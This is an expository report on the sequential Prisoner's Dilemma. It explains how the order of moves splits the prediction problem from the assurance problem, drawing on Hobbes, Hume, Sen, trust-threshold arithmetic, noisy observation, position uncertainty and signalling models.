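# Assurance and prediction in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma: how the order of moves decides who must trust whom

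## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the two problems a cooperator faces

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Economists, philosophers and biologists use it to model situations in which people could gain by working together but have a reason not to. In the usual version the players choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's move. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma one player moves first, and the second sees that move before choosing. Many ordinary exchanges are like this, such as when the buyer of a car has paid and the seller still holds the title. Even if the payoffs are the same in both versions, the order of moves changes who has to trust whom.

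Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the prison story came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with a promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent is the cooperative move, since it helps the accomplice, and confessing is defection.

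Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and this report uses T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0 throughout. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

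| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is better either way, which makes it a strictly dominant move. The partner faces the same payoffs, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

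With these payoffs, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains exactly 1, and a player who switches from defecting to cooperating always raises the partner's payoff by exactly 4 (from 0 to 4, or from 1 to 5). A cooperator therefore gives up 1 so that the partner receives 4. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4q on average and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of q, so a player who cares only about its own payoff doesn't need to predict what the partner will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, to conclude it should defect, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, not whether the other player is rational.

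Some philosophers reject the dominance argument for players who think alike. If the partner is an exact replica, either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating gives each player 4 rather than 1. The argument can also hold when the resemblance is weaker. If r is the probability that the partner's move matches the player's own, cooperating has an expected value of 4r and defecting has one of 5(1 − r) + r, so cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/8. The usual reply is that the player's choice does not cause the replica's, so defecting adds 1 whatever the replica chooses. Philosophers remain divided. Even those who accept the replica argument still have to find out how closely the partner resembles them, which is itself a matter of prediction.

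### Why a conditional cooperator needs both

Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with those who cooperate and defect on those who defect. An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone, so anyone who defects against them gets 5. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours a more demanding principle than conditional cooperation. In *Artificial Morality*, he built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games like this one. His principle of reciprocal cooperation tells a player to cooperate only if the other would cooperate in response to cooperation and would defect otherwise. Against an unconditional cooperator, that player defects and gets 5, while a conditional cooperator cooperates and gets 4.

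In simultaneous play the conditional cooperator has nothing to condition on. The partner's move is out of sight, so the player has to act on a guess about it. This is the prediction problem: telling whether the partner will cooperate. But the partner may be a conditional cooperator as well, guessing about the player in the same way and willing to cooperate only if the guess comes out favourably. So the player also has an assurance problem, which is to make it credible that it will cooperate although defecting would pay more. (The two names are plain labels for the two tasks, and not a standard pair of technical terms.)

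A small change to the payoffs shows how the two problems are connected. A player who dislikes betraying a cooperator might count the 5 from doing so as only 3, with the other three payoffs unchanged. This player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (4 against 3) and to defect on a defector (1 against 0), so it is a conditional cooperator. Cooperating is now worth 4q to it, and defecting 3q + (1 − q), so it cooperates when q is above one half. Its choice therefore depends on the forecast q, which made no difference to the pure payoff-maximiser.

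Two such players would each be glad to cooperate with the other. But neither can see the other's dislike of betrayal in the payoff table, which still lists 5 for defecting. Announcing it does not help much, because a player who intended to defect would make the same announcement.

Suppose Ann, the first of the two, knows for certain that Ben, the second, is a conditional cooperator. She may still defect, because Ben will cooperate only if he expects her to. If she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that he has recognised her as a cooperator, and expects him to defect otherwise, then her q is 0.4 and she defects. She does so even though both of them want to cooperate and she has judged Ben's character correctly, because she doubts that her own assurance has reached him.

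Unlike a weather forecast, Ann's forecast of Ben depends on Ben's forecast of Ann, which depends in turn on what Ben thinks Ann expects of him, and nothing in the simultaneous game ends this regress. If both expect cooperation, both cooperate and both are right, and the same holds for defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version of the problem, in which the two players can see each other's intentions completely and each adopts the rule "imitate the other player". Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these rules, and the rules provide no way to choose between them, so seeing each other's intentions more clearly would not by itself solve the problem.

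Two differences in the payoff table correspond roughly to the two problems. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, calls the first, T − R, greed and the second, P − S, fear. Both equal 1 here. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, which is why a partner might doubt the player's word. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, which is why a mistaken forecast hurts. The match is imperfect, since a partner might also doubt a player who is only afraid, but it helps distinguish games that look similar.

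Psychologists who ran the game in laboratories encountered the same two problems. Early on, they often inferred motives directly from moves. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, citing work by Morton Deutsch from 1958, described cooperating as a show of trust and defecting as a show of suspicion. But a subject who defects may be suspicious and afraid of getting 0, or may be greedy, confident that the partner will cooperate and wanting the 5.

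In their 1977 review, *Twenty Years of Experimental Gaming*, Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel held that a player cooperates only if they have the goal of mutual cooperation and expect the other player to cooperate too. Forming that expectation solves the prediction problem. Having the goal makes a player a conditional cooperator, as both Ann and Ben were, but it doesn't solve the assurance problem. To solve that, a player would have to convince the other that they have the goal, so that the other expects them to cooperate.

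### First performers in Hobbes and Hume

The simultaneous game dates from 1950, but writers worried about trust long before then, and they mostly pictured one person acting before the other. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined war as the whole period, with or without fighting, in which people are known to be disposed to fight and "there is no assurance to the contrary".

Hobbes applied the idea to agreements in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. He called a contract a covenant when at least one party has still to perform and must "in the meantime be trusted". If two people make a covenant with no government over them and neither performs at once, he argued, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after". He thought words were too weak to hold back ambition, avarice and anger.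 Whoever goes first under these conditions "does but betray himself to his enemy", which in the payoffs above means getting 0 while the other gets 5.

Hobbes named two things that could strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in not needing to break it. He thought such pride was too rare to rely on, so he relied on fear and wanted a common power strong enough to compel people to keep their promises. Once that power exists, the person who agreed to go first can no longer reasonably fear that the other won't perform, and is obliged to go first.

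Hobbes excused people from going first without security, but he did not extend that excuse to those who go second, who have already received their side of the bargain. A prisoner of war whose captor releases him on a promise of ransom, for example, is bound to pay even without a government to enforce the promise, because he has already received his life. In the following chapter, Hobbes has the "Foole" ask whether someone in the second position has a *reason* to pay, as well as a duty.

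David Hume described the problem in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). People often cannot complete an exchange of services "at the same instant", he observed, so one of them has to accept uncertainty and depend on the other's gratitude. He gave the example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would profit if the second farmer helped with today's harvest and the first helped with tomorrow's, but neither has any particular kindness for the other. The second farmer expects that the first would not return his help, so he doesn't offer it, and the first farmer treats him the same way the next day. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

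Hume may have meant "confidence" and "security" as near-synonyms, but a little later he writes of security as something one person gives another. On his account, people invent promises because they gain from having signs "by which we might give each other security of our conduct". Someone who uses the sign and then fails to perform faces the penalty of never being trusted again. The farmer who needs help today would like to be able to offer such security.

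Hobbes and Hume identify the same obstacle to cooperation. The person asked to act first has no reason to believe that the other will reciprocate, even though he accepts the terms and agrees that cooperation would be profitable.

### What writers mean by "assurance"

In Hobbes, assurance is a person's grounded confidence in someone they have to rely on. The first performer either has it or lacks it.

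The economist Amartya Sen used the word "assurance" for a particular game in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about how much a society should save. The paper contrasts two situations with many players, which Hammond (2008) describes in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In the "isolation paradox", a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, defecting is better for each person whatever the rest do. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is best for each person if everybody else cooperates, and defecting is better otherwise. Universal cooperation and universal defection are then both equilibria, and players will cooperate if they are sure that everybody else will.

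The two-player relative of Sen's game is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag alone is worth 0. A hunter should go for the stag if the chance that the other will too is above three quarters. R is larger than T, so greed is negative and fear is the only reason to hunt hare. Neither hunter is tempted to abandon a partner who stays, so neither has to convince the other that they would resist temptation. In the terms used above, Sen's "assurance problem" is therefore a prediction problem.

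Because Ann and Ben disliked betrayal, they were in a game of this sort, but neither could tell. Hammond writes that a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem, and one way he discusses is to change the players' preferences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, though, if a player's preferences change and the partner cannot detect it, the partner still has the original doubt.

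Confusingly, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) uses the name "assurance game" for a sequential exchange. Peter may decline to deal, which leaves both players with 0. If he goes ahead, Mary chooses between 1 for each of them and 2 for herself with −1 for him. Mary is tempted to take the 2, so this game is much closer to Hume's farmers than to Sen's savers.

A third usage comes from social psychology. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) distinguishes assurance from trust. Assurance is the perception that a partner's incentives will lead the partner to cooperate. Trust is a favourable bias in judging a partner about whom one has incomplete information. Yamagishi and Yamagishi surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents and found that the Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese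 saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The survey measured attitudes, so it does not show how either group would play the game. Hobbes's sovereign supplies assurance in this sense by punishing those who break covenants. The payoff table alone supplies none, because its incentives favour defection, so a player who cooperates must be relying on something else about the partner.

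In the "assurance problem," as the term applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma here, assurance is something a player gives, namely the credibility of their future cooperation despite a known temptation. Hume's "security of our conduct" is the closest of the older expressions. Assurance can rest on incentives, as with the sovereign, or on character, if the player has some means of showing it. Inspiring confidence is not the same as giving assurance, since a swindler can inspire confidence without being bound to anything. Being honest is not enough to give assurance either, and an honest farmer who cannot prove his honesty may still have to harvest alone.

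## How moving in turn divides the two problems

Game theorists draw the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma as a tree. The first mover chooses one of two branches, cooperate or defect, and the second mover sees that choice before choosing between the same two options. The four possible endings have the same payoffs as in simultaneous play. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

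Backward induction solves the game tree from the last move to the first. A selfish second mover defects whatever the first mover did, because defecting earns it 5 instead of 4 after cooperation and 1 instead of 0 after defection. The first mover can predict this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects too. Hume's farmer reasoned the same way when he decided that his neighbour would not return his help.

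Both players end up with 1, as they did in simultaneous play, so taking turns does not help two selfish players who know each other to be selfish. But while a selfish player in simultaneous play defects whatever it expects its partner to do, the first mover here defects because it expects the second mover to answer cooperation with defection. If it expected the second mover to return cooperation, it might cooperate.

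The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this by writing the sequential game as a table. The first mover still has two moves, but the second mover has four plans, because it can respond to the first mover's choice. It can always cooperate, always defect, copy the first mover, or do the opposite. The first number in each cell is the first mover's payoff.

| | Cooperates always | Defects always | Imitates | Does the opposite |
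|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First mover cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **First mover defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Defecting no longer dominates for the first mover, who gets 4 by cooperating with a second mover who imitates, but only 1 by defecting. The second mover never does worse by always defecting than by following another plan, though sometimes it does no better. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first mover defects and the second mover always defects. This equilibrium is weak because the second mover would lose nothing by switching to imitation.

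If the first mover cooperates and the second imitates, both players get 4. This is not an equilibrium, because the second mover could get 5 by always defecting. The first mover has no incentive to defect, since its payoff would fall to 1. Only the second mover therefore gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, whereas in the simultaneous game either player would.

The Encyclopedia also describes a version that treats the players alike. Each writes down what it will do if it goes first and how it will respond if it goes second, and then a referee picks the order at random. The only equilibrium is for both to defect in both positions. If both write "cooperate first, imitate second", they get 4 each. A player who changes only its first move to defection averages 2.5, while one who changes only its response, to always defect, averages 4.5, so the temptation to defect comes entirely from the second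 position.

### What a selfish first mover needs to believe

Suppose that a share q of second movers are conditional cooperators and the rest are selfish, and that the first mover can't tell them apart. The first mover is selfish as well. If it defects, both kinds of partner defect and it gets P. If it cooperates, it gets R from a conditional cooperator and S from a selfish partner. Cooperating therefore pays when

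qR + (1 − q)S > P

q(R − S) > P − S

q > (P − S)/(R − S) = (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1/4

This is the trust threshold, the probability of a cooperative reply above which the first mover does better on average by cooperating. By cooperating, the first mover risks a guaranteed payoff of 1 for a chance to gain 3 more, so the second mover must cooperate in return more than one time in four.

The first mover in this calculation cares only about its own payoff. It cooperates because, given what it believes about the second mover, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. So one cooperative player is enough for mutual cooperation, as long as that player goes second and the first mover thinks it likely enough that its partner is cooperative.

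The temptation payoff T does not appear in the formula. If T rose from 5 to 50, the threshold would still be 1/4, because a first mover who meets a conditional cooperator cannot get T. A larger T can hurt the first mover only if it leads some second movers to defect when they would otherwise have reciprocated, which lowers q.

Here q is the chance that the second mover will cooperate in response to cooperation, so it excludes second movers who cooperate whatever they see. If a share u of second movers are unconditional cooperators of this kind, cooperating earns the first mover 4(q + u) on average, and defecting earns 5u + (1 − u), or 1 + 4u. The 4u cancels, so the first mover still needs q to be above 1/4, however many unconditional cooperators there are. It cancels exactly only because T − R equals P − S in these payoffs. If every second mover cooperated unconditionally, a selfish first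 mover would defect and collect 5 each time.

Economists often study the same choice as a "trust game". The first player has a sum of money and can keep it or pass it on. Any amount passed on triples, and the second player can keep it all or send some back. If the first player can pass only all or nothing, and the second can return only two thirds or nothing, the Encyclopedia counts the game as a farmer's dilemma. The one small difference is that a second player who receives nothing has no choice to make. With a starting sum of 1, the first player gets 1 by keeping it, 2 by passing it on if the second player reciprocates, and 0 if not, so the threshold is 1/2. The Encyclopedia remarks that the word "trusting" fits only the first player's cooperation. The second player's cooperation looks more like fairness, or evidence that the player deserved the trust.

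### The same people in simultaneous play

When the same people choose at the same moment, the selfish ones defect, and the conditional cooperators decide based on what they expect their partner to do. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) models such people by giving each a private "premium", a psychological payoff from mutual cooperation on top of the money. Suppose the premium is 2, so mutual cooperation is worth R + 2 = 6. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 6p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), so the player cooperates when p is above 1/2. Ann, who counted the 5 from betrayal as 3, had the same threshold, because in both cases mutual cooperation is worth 1 more than betrayal.

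People with smaller premiums need much more confidence that the other player will cooperate. With a premium of 1.1, mutual cooperation is worth 5.1, only slightly more than the 5 from betrayal, so the player cooperates only if p is above 10/11. If the same person moves second, after a cooperative first move, they already know the other player's choice and cooperate because 5.1 is more than 5. Someone who would almost never risk cooperating in simultaneous play can therefore be a reliable second mover.

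Even if every player is a conditional cooperator, mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, since a player who expects defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. When the players move in turn, the first mover can avoid that outcome by cooperating, because the second mover then prefers the 6 from cooperating to the 5 from defecting. The Encyclopedia points out that moving in turn also removes the difficulty in the stag hunt: if one hunter commits to the stag on the first day and the other sees it, the other should join in on the second day.

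Between the two thresholds, the order of moves decides whether anybody cooperates. When q = 0.3 and players move simultaneously, p is at most 0.3, even if all conditional cooperators cooperate. This is below the 1/2 a conditional cooperator needs, so it defects. The selfish players defect too, and every pair gets a total of 2. In sequence, a selfish first mover expects 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Three pairs in ten then reach mutual cooperation and a total of 8, while in the other seven the second mover defects and the total is 5. The average total is 5.9.

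Most of the gain goes to the second movers, who average 4.7, while the first movers average 1.2. Seven first movers in ten end up with nothing. A first mover who dislikes risk, or who minds being cheated more than losing the same amount through bad luck, would want a q well above 1/4.

With more conditional cooperators, simultaneous play can also lead to mutual cooperation, though less often than sequential play. At q = 0.6, conditional cooperators can reasonably cooperate, and if they all do, both players cooperate in 36 per cent of pairs. In sequential play, both cooperate in 60 per cent of pairs, because only the second mover has to be a conditional cooperator. The average total payoff per pair is 5.6 in simultaneous play and 6.8 in sequential play.

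The 2016 paper gets a similar result in a population where premiums vary. In one of its examples, mutual cooperation pays 1.5, mutual defection pays 1, and premiums are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Three quarters of the players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than cheat one. In simultaneous play, only half of all players cooperate, so both cooperate in a quarter of the pairs. In sequential play, all the first movers cooperate and three quarters of the second movers reciprocate. Some players who would cooperate with a cooperator hold back in simultaneous play because they doubt their partner. The paper calls this an "assurance problem", but this report calls it the prediction problem.

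In the example, first movers who could see their partners' premiums would cooperate only with those who would reciprocate. Their average payoff would rise from 1.3125 to 1.375, but second movers' average would fall from 1.5625 to 1.375, lowering the total. The same thing happens with the payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. At q = 0.3, a first mover who could recognise conditional cooperators would average 1.9 rather than 1.2, but the pair's average total would fall from 5.9 to 3.8. The total falls because, compared with mutual defection, betrayed cooperation gains the second mover 4 and loses the first mover only 1. Better prediction helps first movers, and below the trust threshold it also helps the pair, because without it the first mover would not cooperate with anyone.

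### Who has to trust whom

Taking turns gives one problem to each player.

| | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| **Must predict the partner?** | Yes | No, it has seen the move |
| **Must give assurance?** | No, its move comes before the partner's | Yes |
| **Can be exploited?** | Yes, if it cooperates | Not if it defects on defectors |
| **Payoff difference that matters most** | P − S, the loss from misplaced trust | T − R, the gain from betrayal |

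In simultaneous play, both players face both of the differences in the last row, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda calls fear and greed. When they move in turn, only the first mover faces fear, because the second mover can see a defection and respond to it. Greed affects only the second mover, because the first mover has to choose before there is any cooperation to exploit. The first mover therefore cannot exploit a conditional cooperator, even if it wants to.

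This is why only the second mover has to give assurance, called asymmetric assurance here. It needs to do so only for a promise to answer cooperation with cooperation, because keeping that promise gives it 1 less than breaking it. The first mover can already believe a threat to answer defection with defection, because the second mover gets 1 by carrying it out and 0 by relenting. So P − S matters a little for the second mover, because it makes the threat credible without any assurance.

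In simultaneous play, Ann defected because she doubted that Ben had recognised her as a conditional cooperator. If she moves first, she no longer needs to care what he thinks of her. She cooperates, he sees it, and he cooperates, even if he believes she is thoroughly selfish. The regress of guesses ends because Ben doesn't have to guess what Ann will do.

### When the second mover can't rely on what it sees

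The division depends on more than the timing of the moves. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) restates two conditions that the economist Thomas Schelling set out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for commitment to a move to have any value. The commitment has to be irreversible, and the other side has to learn of it reliably. Both conditions apply to a cooperative first move.

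If the first farmer works in a field that the second farmer can't see, the second has to guess whether he worked, and the game is simultaneous even though the first acted a day earlier. A similar problem arises when the first mover can take back his move. Suppose a buyer hands over a cheque but can still stop it after he gets the car. The seller has seen the cheque, but she still has to predict whether he will let it clear, and he now has to convince her that he will, so each has to trust the other again.

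Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the second mover even occasionally misreads the first move. He was writing about leaders who profit by committing themselves before a rival responds, but the same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose the first mover is selfish, the second mover is a conditional cooperator with a premium of 2, and both know this, but the second mover misreads the first move one time in a hundred. Suppose also that the first mover always cooperates and the second always imitates what it sees. If the second mover is sure that the first has cooperated, it should treat any defection it sees as a misreading and cooperate anyway. But then the selfish first mover can defect and get 5. If the second mover is instead sure that the first has defected, it should treat any cooperation it sees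 as a misreading and defect. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore mutual defection, as if the second mover had seen nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, the kind of game Bagwell analysed always has a randomised equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation, and so does the example above. In that equilibrium the first mover cooperates 99 times in a hundred. The second mover always cooperates when it sees cooperation, and cooperates about three times in four when it sees an apparent defection. Real defections are as rare as misreadings, so an apparent defection is equally likely to be either, and the second mover is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in response. The risk of being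 punished is just large enough that the first mover gains nothing by defecting more often. Both players cooperate about 99 per cent of the time.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved more generally that, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one of the outcomes that backward induction allows without noise approximately survives when there is a little noise. Slight noise therefore need not destroy cooperation, but it does leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium, which clear observation would have ruled out. The players again have to work out which equilibrium they are in.

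Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students in Berlin. Their game was a small market in which one firm could gain by committing to an output before its rival chose, so it was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. They split the students into three groups, each with 20 first movers and 20 second movers. Second movers in the first group saw the true move. Those in the second group received a signal that was right 99 per cent of the time, and those in the third received one that was right 90 per cent of the time. The students played five rounds and never met the same partner twice.

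Noise seemed to discourage first movers from committing only at first. With signals that were right 90 per cent of the time, 7 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round, compared with 15 of 20 when second movers saw the true move. By the fifth round the number was 14 in both groups, and with 99 per cent signals it had risen from 13 to 19. Second movers mostly treated the signal as if it were the move. In the games with noise, those who saw the signal for commitment went against it in only 16 of 212 cases, and first movers learned to count on this.

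Experienced people, then, do not conclude that they should ignore the move they see. This result is somewhat reassuring for a first mover in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if its partner is a conditional cooperator. The second mover in the market game benefited from responding to the leader's move, whereas a selfish second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best by defecting even when it clearly sees that the first mover cooperated.

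Checking the first move can be a problem even when the check is perfectly accurate. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. For example, a conditional cooperator who moves second has no reason to pay to check if they are sure the first mover has cooperated. But a selfish first mover who expects them not to check will defect. The result assumes perfectly rational players, but the paper finds that commitment regains its value in models where players sometimes make mistakes.

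### When the players don't know who is first

The second mover is tempted to defect because it knows that it moves second and that a defection will go unanswered. A player who can't tell whether the other has already moved doesn't know this. *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997) shows that under the right conditions this uncertainty can support cooperation among any number of players.

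Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, applies the idea to two prisoners. They hire a lawyer to schedule their separate meetings with the prosecutor in a random order and attend both. They tell the lawyer to advise each of them to confess if the other has already confessed, to advise silence otherwise, and to tell them nothing else. A prisoner advised to stay silent is therefore either first, or second after a partner who stayed silent, and can't tell which.

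Suppose both prisoners intend to follow the advice, and one who is told to cooperate considers defecting. If he cooperates, he gets 4 whether he moves first or second. If he defects and is first, the lawyer tells his partner, who also defects, and he gets 1. If he defects and is second, his partner has already cooperated and he gets 5. He is equally likely to be first or second, so defecting is worth 3 on average and he cooperates. A prisoner who learns that the other has defected does better to defect too, because he gets 1 instead of 0. In general, the scheme works if T − R is no greater than R − P, and here T − R is 1 and R − P is 3.

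Neither prisoner needs to be a conditional cooperator. Both can be entirely selfish, and known to be, which would guarantee defection in the ordinary sequential game. The lawyer must tell a prisoner if his partner has defected, but not if his partner has stayed silent. A prisoner who learned that his partner had stayed silent would know that he was second and would take the 5.

The two orders need not be equally likely either. If w is the probability that a prisoner is first, defecting is worth w + 5(1 − w), or 5 − 4w, which is no more than 4 as long as w is at least 1/4. A lawyer who saw one client first three times in four could still keep both of them silent. If the lawyer saw that client first any more often, the other would do better by defecting. Salcedo makes the more general point that such a scheme can deter only a player who might be moving first, and the two players can't both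 be certain to move first.

The prisoners still have to predict each other. If both intend to defect whatever the lawyer advises, a prisoner who hears no bad news can infer that he is first and that his partner will defect even if he cooperates. He therefore defects too, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If instead a share c of people follow the plan and the rest always defect, the best choice depends on c. We give the two positions equal weight and consider a prisoner who has heard no bad news. Cooperating gets him 4c in the first position. In the second position it gets him 4 if his partner has cooperated, which happens in a share c of cases, so the total over the two positions is 8c. Defecting gets him 1 in the first position and 5c in the second. Cooperating is better only if 8c is greater than 1 + 5c, which requires c to be above 1/3.

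Gallice and Monzón (2018), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, study players who choose one after another without knowing their place in the order. Each player sees what some of the earlier players did. A player who sees only cooperation has a reason to cooperate, because someone later may see that choice and follow it. Full cooperation can then be an equilibrium among selfish players, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in games where people contribute to a common fund.

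Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, tested this on 85 subjects in groups of five. They set T at 600, R at 500, P at 100 and S at 50, so the gain from defecting on cooperators was small compared with what everyone would lose if cooperation broke down. A subject who saw two cooperators could have been third, fourth or last. In the cooperative equilibrium such a subject cooperates, but only 37.6 per cent did. Anwar and colleagues classified 48 per cent of the subjects as free-riders and found that 27.6 per cent behaved as the theory predicts.

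The theory does not depend on people being kind, so the free-riders' selfishness alone does not explain the result. Some of them may not have considered that later movers would react to their choices. Others may have considered this but doubted that later movers would follow a good example. Nearly half of the subjects were free-riding, so this doubt would often have been correct.

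## Prediction: how a first mover can tell whom to trust

A first mover who knows nothing about its partner has to base its choice on the share of second movers who are trustworthy, meaning that they answer cooperation with cooperation. If that share is 20 per cent, it is below the trust threshold of 1/4, so the first mover should defect, even though one partner in five would have returned its cooperation.

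A signal about the partner can change this. It might be a nervous laugh, a reference from a former employer or a credit record. For the arithmetic, all that matters is how often each kind of partner gives a good signal. The hit rate, h, is the share of trustworthy second movers who give one, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of untrustworthy second movers who give one anyway. If h is 0.7 and f is 0.3, 100 second movers divide like this:

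| | Good signal | Bad signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Untrustworthy** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 38 partners with a good signal, 14 (37 per cent) are trustworthy, and of the 62 with a bad signal, 6 (10 per cent) are. The threshold of 25 per cent lies between the two, so the first mover should cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. It then averages 1.18, compared with 1 if it defects against everyone. Most of the partners it trusts defect, but it loses only 1 to each of them and gains 3 from each of the others.

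The same signal is useless when trustworthy second movers are much rarer or much more common, because it doesn't change what the first mover should do. If only 10 per cent of second movers are trustworthy, a good signal raises the estimated chance that this one is trustworthy to 21 per cent, and the first mover should still defect. If half are trustworthy, a bad signal lowers the estimate to 30 per cent, and the first mover should still cooperate.

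The signal is useful to a first mover who cares about its payoff only if the share of trustworthy partners is between 12.5 and 43.75 per cent. These limits follow from the trust threshold, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 3 that a partner is trustworthy. A good signal multiplies the odds by h/f, here 7/3, so it lifts them above the threshold only if they start above 1 to 7, a share of 12.5 per cent. A bad signal multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f), here 3/7, so it brings them below the threshold only if they start below 7 to 9, a share of 43.75 per cent.

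### When being trustworthy pays

A trustworthy second mover gives up 1 every time it returns cooperation. It can still do better than a cheat if first movers trust it more often. (Whether a rational player could bring itself to return the cooperation is a separate matter. Here trustworthiness is simply a trait that some players have.) When first movers act on the signal, the two kinds of second mover earn, on average:

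trustworthy: hR + (1 − h)P = 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1

untrustworthy: fT + (1 − f)P = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

So trustworthiness pays when

h(R − P) > f(T − P)

h/f > (T − P)/(R − P) = 4/3

A first mover's trust is worth 4 to a cheat and 3 to an honest partner, so to do better than the cheat, the honest partner has to be trusted more than a third more often. The signal in the example easily meets this condition, since 0.7 is more than twice 0.3.

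First movers use the signal only when the share of trustworthy second movers is between 12.5 and 43.75 per cent, although that share does not appear in this condition. Above that range, they trust everyone, so trustworthy second movers get 4 and cheats get 5. Below it, they trust no one, and both kinds of second mover get 1.

Suppose that whichever kind earns more becomes more common, because people imitate success or because the successful leave more offspring. The trustworthy share then grows when it is between 12.5 and 43.75 per cent and shrinks when it is higher, so it settles at 43.75 per cent. At that share, a first mover earns the same on average whether or not they trust a partner with a bad signal. If first movers trust 47 per cent of those partners, both kinds of second mover earn about 3.5 and neither displaces the other. Cheats survive because trustworthy people are common enough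 that first movers trust some partners despite a bad signal.

A population in which fewer than 12.5 per cent are honest at the start stays below that level. Honest second movers get no chance to show their honesty, and when a first mover trusts someone by mistake, a cheat gets 5 and an honest partner only 4, so honesty, if anything, becomes rarer.

### Emotions as signals, and the cost of checking

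In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions could provide such a signal. People who would feel guilty about cheating value the 5 at less than its face value, as Ann did, so they prefer to return cooperation. On Frank's account, the same feelings also show in the face and voice, where they are hard to fake. If nobody could see them, cheats would earn more and conscience would die out, but nobody would deal with cheats if everybody could see them perfectly. Frank expected both cheats and people with a conscience to persist when telling them apart takes effort.

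How much effort a first mover puts into judging a partner should depend on what is at stake. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes Frank's argument that natural selection will favour more scrutiny as meeting a cheat does more harm. In this example, the 70/30 signal is worth at most 0.3 to a first mover. If the payoff from misplaced trust were −2 instead of 0, the signal would be worth up to 0.6. But cheats also gain more from acting convincingly when honest people are worth imitating. The same paper suggests an evolutionary arms race between reading others and manipulating them, which might end in a standoff or with one side ahead. Better acting raises f, and trustworthiness stops being an advantage once f reaches three quarters of h.

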